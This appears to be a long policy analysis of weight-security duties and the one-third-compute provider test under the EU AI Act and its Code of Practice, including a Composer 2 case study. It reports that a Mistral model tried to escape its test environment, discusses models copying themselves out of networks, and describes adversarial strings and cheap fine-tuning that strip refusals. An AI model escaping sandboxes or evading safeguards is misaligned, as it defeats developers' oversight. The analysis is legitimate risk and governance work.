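The preview's score fell from 38 to 25 after Artificial Analysis moved to version 5.0.1 of the index, so the fall does not mean that the model got worse. The new version combines nine tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and several on science and office work. Comparing the final model's 26 with MiMo's older score of 46 would greatly exaggerate the gap. A company that relies on the exemption should compare both models on the same version of a test and repeat the comparison when the test changes.

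According to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions*, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment, and that the company had expected this and was able to prevent it. If the model was exempt, the Code's sandbox measure did not apply to it, even though the company evidently needed a barrier of that kind. The existence of five stronger open models did not reduce the risk of this model getting out of its test environment.

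Mistral also has unpublished versions. Before the release, it offered security experts and government authorities a version with fewer safety restrictions. According to news.at, selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense get a specialised variant. If that variant is better at cyberattacks than every open model, including the published Mistral Large 4, the exemption should not cover it.

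## Is protecting weights pointless once comparable models are open?

The Code's exemption for weaker models turns a more general argument into a rule. The argument has four steps:

1. Stolen weights do harm only through the capabilities they give the thief.
2. Anyone can already download a model with comparable capabilities.
3. The theft therefore adds no risk.
4. Spending money to prevent the theft is therefore a waste.

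The third step follows if the first two are true. The fourth also relies on the easily overlooked assumption that the protections do nothing except prevent theft.

### Who makes the argument

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) made a case for guarding weights, and the Code later drew on that case. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. Someone who steals the weights of such a model avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it. RAND estimated that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

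RAND argued for this protection only for models whose weights are critical to secure, and it accepted that once a developer has published a model, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". The futility argument extends that concession from copies of one model to different models with similar abilities.

Some AI companies have written versions of the argument into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered how their models' risks compared with those of competitors' models. Google came closest to the futility argument. The September 2025 version of its framework, which the paper quotes, allowed for lower security if a model's capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of other publicly available models with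 weaker security. In that case, Google wrote, the "marginal benefit of higher security is limited". Google replaced that version with *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) in April 2026.

In policies from 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the right to relax their safeguards if another developer's equally dangerous model had weaker ones, though neither company called security pointless. Anthropic, which has since rewritten its policy, reasoned that the added risk "attributable to us would be small". OpenAI said it would relax its safeguards only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase, and that it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

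Google's comparison was looser than the Code's, which counts only downloadable models. Google's "publicly available" models could include a rival's closed model that has poor security but that nobody has stolen yet. Suppose two companies have equally capable closed models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights this year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model gets out is

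1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%

If one company cuts its own chance to 2% and the other does nothing, the total still falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.8, or about 22%, which is a large improvement. The futility argument therefore works only if the comparable model is already out.

### Theft by states

According to the South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI to maintain US lead*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because the United States' adversaries are "great at espionage" and models that fit on a thumb drive are relatively easy to steal. He made the argument in an essay of 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1.

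Zuckerberg's claim about the likelihood of theft is hard to reconcile with the futility argument, which is about how much a theft adds. His point matters only if closed models are worth stealing, but a foreign intelligence service has little reason to steal one if an equally good model is free to download.

RAND partly agreed with him. In 2024, it considered protection against the strongest states' top-priority operations "currently not possible". Some experts it interviewed doubted that any system could slow such an operation down much, while others thought the measures RAND recommends against crime syndicates would be enough against any attacker.

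Even if Zuckerberg is right about the strongest states, criminals and disgruntled employees are much easier to stop. By RAND's definitions, a leading state can run more than 100 routine operations a year but gives only a handful top priority. Security that stops only routine operations therefore still forces a state to choose which companies are worth its best efforts.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

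A rival can also copy a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by sending it many requests and training another model to imitate the answers. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and used them to train the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions.

Companies have since complained of distillation on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. From its third security level upwards, RAND recommends limiting the number of requests made with the same credentials, but such a limit would probably miss a campaign averaging fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

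A rival gains less by stealing a model's weights when it can obtain more through distillation, but distillation is an imperfect substitute. DeepSeek trained another company's 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's R1 model. The smaller model came close to R1, solving 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition where R1 solved 80%. But DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to train on, which providers of closed models often hide.

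Dangerous abilities are harder to distil than ordinary ones because the closed model refuses many of the relevant requests. Someone who wants thousands of answers about making a pathogen more dangerous has to get past those refusals repeatedly without being banned. A thief with the weights can train the refusals away once and then generate as many answers as the available computing power allows. Distillation therefore weakens the commercial case for guarding weights more than it weakens the safety case.

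### Comparable at what, and in whose hands

The second step of the argument requires an open model that is as good as the stolen one at each dangerous task, which an average score cannot establish. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves when released. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open GLM models. Their standard is for release decisions, but it also suits comparing a stolen model with an open one.

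This standard supports the futility argument in one respect. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who cannot alter a model, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups, who can. A professional team can remove an open model's safeguards and upload the result. Ordinary users can then download it. The public can therefore use the most capable altered version that anyone has shared, which may be considerably more dangerous than the version the company released.

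The same standard can also reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary tests. Research cited by Tse and colleagues found that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. For example, an open model might score 40 on a dangerous task with its safeguards and 50 without them, while a larger closed model might score 42 and 65. A company that compared only the scores with safeguards would conclude that the two were nearly equal, but a thief who removed the closed model's safeguards would have a much more capable tool than the open model.

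Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make such comparisons reliably. Even judging one's own model is difficult. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A competitor's published scores may be exaggerated or based on different methods, and a company may not know what safeguards the competitor has.

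These objections are weaker when the other model is open. A company can download it and test both models the same way, and the open model's safeguards hardly matter if anyone can remove them. But the company still has a financial interest in finding that the open model is just as capable, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to check the result.

### Measuring what a theft adds

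*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed the best-known method for judging marginal risk. The paper defines this as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. The method is designed for open releases, but each of its six steps has a counterpart for weight theft.

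| Step | Question about an open release | Question about a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? | Who would steal the model, and for what kind of attack? |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without open models? | What can the thief already do with open models? |
| 3. Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Do the same defences work against a stolen model? |
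| 4. Marginal risk | What does the open model add? | Is the stolen model better at this task once its refusals are gone? |
| 5. New defences | How easily could defenders adapt? | Could defenders adapt to a model that they cannot examine? |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions does the answer depend on? | How wrong could the comparison be, and when will it go out of date? |

At the fifth step, stolen and open models differ in a way that test scores do not capture. Defenders can download an open model, learn what its attacks look like and prepare for them. If someone secretly steals a model, only the thief and the developer can study it, and the developer may not know about the theft.

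Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. They concluded that those studies could not show that open models had increased the risks, not that the risks were small. In two cases they analyzed themselves, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and many of those models ran on an ordinary phone or laptop.

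The cybersecurity finding is now out of date. It depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, but by late 2026 an open model could reproduce and patch most of the real flaws in one test. The method is still useful, though the analysis needs repeating as models improve.

Williams and colleagues describe three conditions under which a company can lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing misuse. They are sceptical about all three when a company relaxes the safeguards on a service that the public uses. For theft, the conditions are easier to meet:

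- **Criminals must know about the other dangerous model.** An ordinary user of a chatbot may not, but anyone capable of stealing weights from an AI company surely knows about the leading open models.
- **Switching to it must be easy.** Moving from a chatbot to a model that one has to host takes effort. A thief has to host the stolen model anyway, and open models come with ready-made software.
- **The two models must not be more useful together than apart.** This condition fails if the stolen model is better at even one stage of an attack, since the thief can use the open model for the rest.

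The third step of the futility argument is therefore more plausible for theft than for safeguards in general, if the open model is at least as good as the protected one at every dangerous task.

### When the baseline keeps rising

The fake images also illustrate the main objection to reasoning about marginal risk, which is that the baseline comes to include existing harm. Compared with Photoshop, open image models added considerable risk. Now that those models are on so many computers, stealing another of similar quality would add almost no risk, even though the harm is no smaller than before.

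*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) describes two baselines for judging the risk a new model adds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline is the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If ten successive releases are each approved for adding only 10% to the risk that existed before them, the total grows to 1.1^10, about 2.6 times the original level.

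The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep". Tse and colleagues give the same warning about successive open releases, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts. Williams and colleagues add that the least careful company can set the standard for everyone. The online forum post *marginal risk is bs* questions whether each company's contribution is small, because with only three to ten leading developers, one company's share of the risk might be between a tenth and a third of the total.

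The Frontier Model Forum notes that fixed baselines could also hold back a developer whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Even if the baseline rises, total harm may not, because defences can improve at the same time. Tse and colleagues therefore weigh a model's capabilities against society's ability to withstand attacks. Open models can strengthen that ability by giving defenders tools they can run and adapt themselves. Tse and colleagues also cite the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the view that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk.

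The objection is strong when a company decides whether to publish a model. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models helps show how much that release added, but it cannot show that the resulting biological risk was acceptable. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls such a comparison a "moving target" and points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss against its own fixed danger threshold, and that result deserves more weight because another company's release cannot change it.

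The objection has less force against the Code's exemption from security. A model qualifies only if it is less capable than an open one, so stealing it and posting it online would not make the best open model any more capable. A rule that also exempted slightly better models would be much worse, because each leaked model could become the baseline for the next exemption. Google's phrase "meaningfully different" could be read to allow exemptions for slightly better models.

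If the total risk from open models is already too high, guarding a weaker closed model will do little to reduce it. It is better to act before someone publishes the stronger model.

### What weight security protects besides capabilities

A thief who steals the weights of a widely used model can use them to look for weaknesses in the service that the company still runs. The first step of the argument therefore depends on a false assumption about such models, that a thief wants the weights only for what the model can do.

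In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions used the weights of open models to calculate strings of text that made those models ignore their safety training. Many of the strings also worked on closed models whose weights the researchers had never seen. An attacker with the closed model's own weights would not have to hope that strings found on other models also worked on it, and could test millions of strings without the company noticing. If thousands of businesses let the model read their email or run software, the attacker could look for text that makes it leak data or carry out harmful commands. Downloading a better open model would not give the attacker the same information.

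Weights can also reveal trade secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is almost a threefold gain each year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). The study notes that access to the weights can reveal some of these innovations. A model that trails the best open one could still contain a technique that would help a well-funded rival build a better model.

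This reason for security has limits. Weights reveal much more about a model's structure than about how the company trained it, and techniques also leak through conversations, documents and departing employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain them. Companies already have commercial reasons to guard their techniques, so regulators need to focus mainly on techniques that make dangerous models easier to build.

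The unstated assumption behind the fourth step also fails, because many measures that prevent theft also protect against sabotage. RAND excluded tampering from its 2024 study, but the measures it lists against crime syndicates include regular checks that systems still match a trusted configuration, which would help detect sabotage.

Protecting weights also matters when a model could copy itself out of a company's network, even if a comparable model is already open. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. A second such model almost doubles the chance, to about 2%, and the two might interact in ways that make matters worse. The calculation is the same whether or not the first model is open.

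Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is compatible with Williams and colleagues' point, because even if openness doesn't increase the danger from a particular model, it doesn't remove the danger from the next one.

### The cost of strong security and the time it takes

RAND's five security levels correspond to its five categories of attackers. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and RAND warns that the cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next.

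| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, software updates | Not specified |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult | Two |
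| 4 | Routine operations by leading states | Isolated storage, limits on output built into the hardware | Four |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Storage on a network with no outside connection | Eight |

The first two security levels are mostly good practice that any technology company should follow. At the upper levels, researchers lose direct access to the weights, repairs take longer, and the company may have to redesign its data centres. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the most disruptive measures were justified, and some thought that at most a few dozen people should be able to access the weights.

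Some of these measures take years to put in place. A company whose current model is weaker than an open one might reasonably decide that it needs little protection, but could then be unprepared to protect its next model. If isolated storage takes 18 months to build and the company will start training a world-leading model in six months, it will have to either delay training or go without the storage for a year.

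Companies therefore have to plan for models that do not exist yet. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes Sella Nevo, co-author of the 2024 RAND report, as saying it was "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years. The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that his timing was about right.

The need to plan ahead justifies more investment at some companies than at others. A leading closed model may need protection for only seven to ten months before an open one overtakes it, so a two-year building project makes little sense for one model. It makes sense for a company that expects to release a series of leading models, because each will need the same facilities. A company that has always trailed the open models and has no realistic plan to overtake them gains far less.

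### Smaller providers and proportionality

Strong security has high fixed costs. A specialist team costs roughly the same whether its employer earns €50 million or €50 billion a year, and the Code does not relax its security requirements for small companies. If every provider above the compute threshold had to withstand attacks by crime syndicates regardless of what its model could do, some would probably leave the market or stop training large models, with little gain in safety.

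AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* presents a broader version of this concern. It cautions against treating "paywalls and firewalls" as primary tools against catastrophic risk, since software companies can fix flaws, banks can block payments and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. The article is mainly about rules restricting open releases, but if its proposed defences work, they will also reduce the harm from stolen models, and so the value of strong weight security. These defences do little against a new kind of attack that nobody has prepared for.

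A rough calculation shows what proportionality could mean in practice. Suppose better security cuts a company's annual chance of theft from 5% to 1%. The company believes that an open model is better at every dangerous task, but there is a 10% chance that it has missed something, in which case a theft would cause €500 million of harm. The security is then worth

0.04 × 0.1 × €500 million = €2 million a year

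These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why a comparable open model rarely makes all security worthless. It would easily justify spending €200,000 a year on security measures, but not €20 million. If there were no comparable open model and a theft were certain to cause the harm, the same security would be worth €20 million a year.

The Code does not require companies to protect weights that anyone can download. Protecting a weaker but unpublished model makes more sense, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what it can do, and the company may not know either until it has finished testing.

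### The models for which the argument works

The argument that protecting weights is pointless is strongest for old closed models. GPT-4 was one of the most capable models when OpenAI launched it in March 2023, and OpenAI has never published its weights. The best open models of late 2026 are far more capable, almost certainly at every task relevant to a systemic risk. Someone who stole GPT-4's weights today would gain very little that they couldn't get by downloading an open model for free.

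The argument that protecting weights is pointless is much less convincing for a model that is close to the best open one, because published test scores rarely settle such a close comparison. The company should keep its protections unless its own tests show that the open model is clearly ahead on every dangerous ability. For the leading closed models, the argument rests on a false premise, because no comparable open model exists yet.

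Companies that publish their models may also need to keep the weights secret until then, because a theft would defeat a staged release. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Whether a theft during the first stage would have added much risk depends on how GLM-5.3 compared with the open models available at the time.

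Where the argument holds, it justifies dropping only the expensive measures whose sole purpose is to keep the weights secret. The company should keep the basic protections of RAND's first two levels, its defences against sabotage, and its barriers around models that might escape. If customers still use the model, the company should also keep restricting access to the weights so that attackers cannot study them for weaknesses in the service.

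Once an old version has clearly fallen behind an open model, the company can usually treat the question as settled for that version, because nobody can take back the open model's weights. It would need to reconsider only if someone found a way to make the old version much more capable and the same method worked less well on the open model.

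## When someone who modifies an open model becomes its provider

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train them further and sell or publish the result. If the law treats that person or company as the provider of a new model, they must carry out a provider's duties, which for a systemic-risk model include security. The European Commission decides this mainly by how much computing power the modification used. Almost everyone who fine-tunes an open model uses too little to count as a provider, but at least one company has probably used enough.

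### What the Act leaves open

Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, such as one used in recruitment, becomes its provider. No article contains a similar rule for general-purpose models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) derives one from recital 97, which mentions fine-tuning models into new ones, and from Article 3(3), which defines a provider as whoever develops a model and places it on the market.

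Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, also consider the opposite reading, that fine-tuning a general-purpose model never makes anyone its provider. They reject it mainly because of recital 109, which limits a provider's duties after a modification to the modification itself. The original provider often doesn't know about the modification, so giving it those duties would make little sense. They give the example of a company that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the company were not a provider, nobody would have to assess the new model's risks under Article 55. They accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

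The European Commission agrees that a downstream modifier can become a provider, but only if the modified model differs significantly from the original in how general it is, what it can do or the systemic risk it poses. The Commission draws on the EU's general guidance on product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. The modifier must also place the modified model on the market, so someone who fine-tunes a model for private use is not a provider.

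### One third of the original compute

The Guidelines give an indicative criterion for a significant change: the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into training the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is about 1.3 × 10^25. Fine-tuning all 405 billion parameters on one billion tokens takes

6 × 405 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

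which is about 5,000 times too little. To reach the line, a modifier would need roughly 7 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, if they ran at the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own examples. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million.

If the same formula applies to the original training and to the modification, the number of parameters cancels out. A modifier then exceeds the threshold by training on more than one third as many tokens as the original developer did, which for Llama 3.1 405B means more than 5.2 trillion. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a single fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify large models.

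If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes one third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

| Compute used to train the original | Line if the modifier knows or can estimate it | Line if not |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (systemic risk) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
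| 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

In the second row, not knowing the figure makes the threshold 60 times stricter. This could especially affect open models, because the Act's open-source waivers exempt many of their providers from giving documentation to companies that build on them. Modifiers avoid this problem if the provider publishes the model's parameter and token counts.

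The European Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. The Guidelines are less firm and treat that threshold only as an indication of whether the change is significant. A modifier below it could therefore still be a provider in principle, though it could cite the FAQ in its defence.

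### When the total passes 10^25

Suppose someone takes an open model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and modifies it using another 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither amount reaches the systemic-risk threshold. The modification uses 83% as much compute as the original training, so the modifier becomes the provider of the new model.

The Guidelines' section on modifiers covers only original models that already have systemic risk. It presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk and requires its new provider to notify the Commission. For other originals, the annex on training compute requires a developer that starts from existing weights to include the compute used to produce them in the cumulative total. The total here is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption of systemic risk applies and the modifier must notify the Commission. Recital 111 supports this by listing fine-tuning among the activities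 that count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise concludes that fine-tuning compute probably counts towards the threshold.

Under the indicative one-third test, a modified model can cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, above which the Act presumes systemic risk, without anyone counting as its provider. If the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The modifier does not become the provider, because the modification used less than a third of the original compute (31%), and the original provider did not make the change. The same can happen with any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, since adding a third to 7.5 × 10^24 gives 10^25.

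The AI Office could argue that the presumption is in the Act, while the one-third test is only in non-binding guidelines, and that crossing the presumption's threshold is itself a significant change in systemic risk. The modifier could reply that 31% more compute rarely transforms a model. The AI Office has the better legal argument, but it would be asking a company to disregard the Commission's own published test.

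The relative line also permits very large modifications to the largest models. For a model trained with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is above 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama 3.1 405B without crossing it, although a model trained from scratch with the same amount of compute would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

### Which operations count

The Guidelines define training compute in two ways. For systemic-risk models, and for deciding whether a model is one, training compute is the cumulative total, including compute used to generate private training data. For other models, it includes only operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. The paragraph on the one-third test cites this definition under the wrong number (115 instead of 118) and does not specify which version applies to the modification.

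The difference matters for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns from everything it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the compute. If it learns from only one attempt in ten, generation accounts for more than three quarters. Whether a modifier near the threshold becomes a provider could therefore depend on the definition.

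Estimates may also be off by up to 30% in either direction. The one-third test compares two estimates, so the errors can compound. If a modifier estimates that it used 30% of the original compute, the true share could be as low as

0.30 × 0.7 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 16%

or as high as

0.30 × 1.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 56%

The modifier's estimated share would need to be less than about 18% to be sure of staying below one third even in the worst case. The Guidelines do not explain how to treat a result closer to one third, but they expect providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

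### Chains of modifiers and merged models

Suppose three unrelated companies modify a 6 × 10^24 FLOP model one after another, and each adds 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 2 × 10^24. Together they add 90% of the original compute, bringing the total to 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP, but none of them becomes a provider under the indicative criterion.

The Guidelines do not specify whether the third company's "original model" is the first model or the version it received from the second company. If it is the version it received, the threshold rises with each modification, reaching 3.2 × 10^24 for the third company.

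A single company cannot use this gap by dividing the work among contractors, because Article 3(3) also covers anyone who has a model developed and markets it under their own name. Ordinary fine-tuning would take hundreds or thousands of rounds to add up to the threshold. The gap therefore matters only where several independent companies each make a very large modification.

Comparing the latest model directly with the original would catch small modifications that add up to a large change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, proposes scoring both models on several broad capabilities and adding up the differences. If three modifications each raise one capability by 8 points, each version is only 8 points from the one before, but the last is 24 points from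 the original. The study leaves policymakers to decide how large a difference makes a model new.

Merging is a harder case for a compute test, because averaging two sets of weights takes almost no compute. Suppose two companies each use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to further train the same open model, which was originally trained with 7 × 10^24, and a third company merges their versions. Counting the shared original once, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. The third company used almost none of that compute itself, and even if the other version's 2 × 10^24 counted as part of its modification, that would be only 22% of the 9 × 10^24 behind the version it started from. Under the indicative criterion, no company counts as the provider of a model above the threshold in this case either.

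The total probably overstates the merged model's abilities, since merging two similar models rarely achieves as much as training one model for longer. The company could contest the classification on that ground, but it would first have to accept that it is the provider.

### Distillation and fine-tuning on someone else's servers

A developer who trains a new model from scratch to imitate an open one is the provider of the new model. The one-third test does not apply, because the developer has not modified the open model's weights. If the developer instead trains a small open model on a larger model's answers, it has modified the small model, so the one-third threshold is based on the small model's training compute. In both cases, the compute used to train the model being imitated does not count towards the new model's total.

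Hacker and Holweg think the law should presume that a model distilled from one above a compute threshold has that model's capabilities unless the evidence shows otherwise. This fits the way distillation works, but it would sometimes be too strict, because small distilled models often lack much of the larger model's knowledge.

It can also be unclear who has modified a model. Many companies fine-tune a model on examples that a customer uploads, without giving the customer the weights. In a footnote to the Guidelines, the European Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer made the modification. If the original provider keeps the weights on its servers, the change is probably part of its own model's lifecycle, and the customer does not become a provider.

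This footnote is less useful for open models, because a customer can use a hosting company that is neither the original developer nor the company selling the finished model. The original developer has no control over the weights on the host's servers. If the customer chooses the training data, can decide what happens to the weights and sells the result under its own name, it looks like the modifier even if the weights never leave those servers.

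### Composer 2, a probable real case

In July 2025, the Commission thought that few modifications might meet its criterion, but that the number could grow. Eight months later, the American software company Cursor released Composer 2, a programming model built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Cursor did not mention Kimi at launch. After users discovered the connection, Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, wrote in a post reproduced by Dataconomy that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) gives the same account. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes the quarter as a share of the pre-training alone, but Robinson's post refers to all the compute.

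By Robinson's figure, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the one-third threshold. Cursor would fall below the threshold only if more than eight ninths of its compute did not count. The figure is rough, and Robinson did not specify whether he was comparing operations, processor time or cost, but an error that large seems unlikely.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained the model. It first continued pre-training on a large set of data consisting mostly of code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that resembled its customers' work. It measured these changes, running both models in its own test software:

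| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own programming tasks) | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on the command line) | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (repairing software in several programming languages) | 65.1% | 73.7% |

Moonshot's own score for Kimi K2.5 on the last test was 73.0%, so the improvement there may come mostly from the test software. The gains on the other two tests are large enough to suggest a significant change in capabilities, at least in programming.

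**Whether it exceeds 10^25.** Cursor does not appear to have published a total in FLOP, but it is possible to estimate one. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot reported training its predecessor on 15.5 trillion tokens and then using about 15 trillion more for K2.5. That gives

6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

If the base model's training compute was a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would be below the 10^25 threshold only if the base accounted for nearly 60% of it. Composer 2 therefore appears to be a real example of an open model below the threshold becoming a presumed systemic-risk model after another developer trained it further.

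Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model. According to The Decoder, its co-founder Aman Sanger said that the model would not help people do their taxes and could not write poems. The Guidelines exclude models that can perform only a narrow set of tasks well, such as transcribing speech. But they treat code as a form of text, and none of their examples of narrow models is a programming model. Hacker and Holweg argue that programming is not narrow, because code runs everything from trading systems to medical devices. Composer 2 also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web. A model built on a general one probably keeps many of that model's other abilities, so Cursor would need test results to support its argument.

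Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through a platform hosted by the company Fireworks, according to a Moonshot post quoted by Willison (2026). Cursor says that Fireworks ran copies of the model to generate attempts at the training tasks, while Cursor's own training system calculated the new weights and sent them to Fireworks. Cursor therefore seems to be the modifier. If it sells Composer 2 in the EU, it is probably the provider of a systemic-risk model. Neither Cursor nor the Commission appears to have said publicly how it classifies the model.

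Hacker and Holweg would probably reach the same result without measuring compute. They argue that a company that puts its own name on someone else's general-purpose model should count as its provider, as already happens with high-risk systems. The Guidelines do not adopt this rule, which would apply even to companies that have changed only the label.

The successor, Composer 2.5, may have exceeded the one-third threshold by an even wider margin. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that it starts from the same Kimi weights. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, 85% of the compute budget went to further training. The article does not make clear whether that budget includes the compute used to train the base model. If it does, the further training used almost six times as much compute as the base. The one-third test will not matter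 for the much larger model that Cursor is training from scratch with SpaceXAI.

### Small modifications with large effects

The main criticism of the one-third test is that the compute used for a modification can be a poor guide to its effect. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba on 1,000 worked solutions to difficult problems. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the model's score in a mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%. Under the Commission's assumptions about the chips, the fine-tuning took about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/280,000 of the compute used to train the original model. This was a large change for so little compute, although the competition had only 30 problems and the training may mostly have drawn out abilities that the model already had.

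Research reviewed by O'Brien and colleagues found that undoing safety training can take just as little compute. The company in Hacker and Holweg's hate-speech example would also fall far below the one-third threshold, so it would not count as a provider, even though they used the example to show why some modifiers must.

The Commission acknowledges that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It chose compute because a single number reflects both model size and the amount of data, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. An easy estimate matters because thousands of people fine-tune models, and most could not afford extensive testing to find out whether the law applies to them.

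The Commission also argues that the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risks. This implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is a good answer to part of the criticism. A signatory that publishes a systemic-risk model has to consider beforehand what people could do by fine-tuning it, including cheaply removing its refusals.

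That answer does not work when the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold, because its provider had no duty to assess systemic risks. It also depends on small modifications having predictable effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that reliably bounds how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon.

They would prefer to measure the change itself and treat compute as a possible shortcut, once experiments have shown how well it predicts the result. Besides comparing capabilities, they describe a measure of how often two models give the same answers:

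similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

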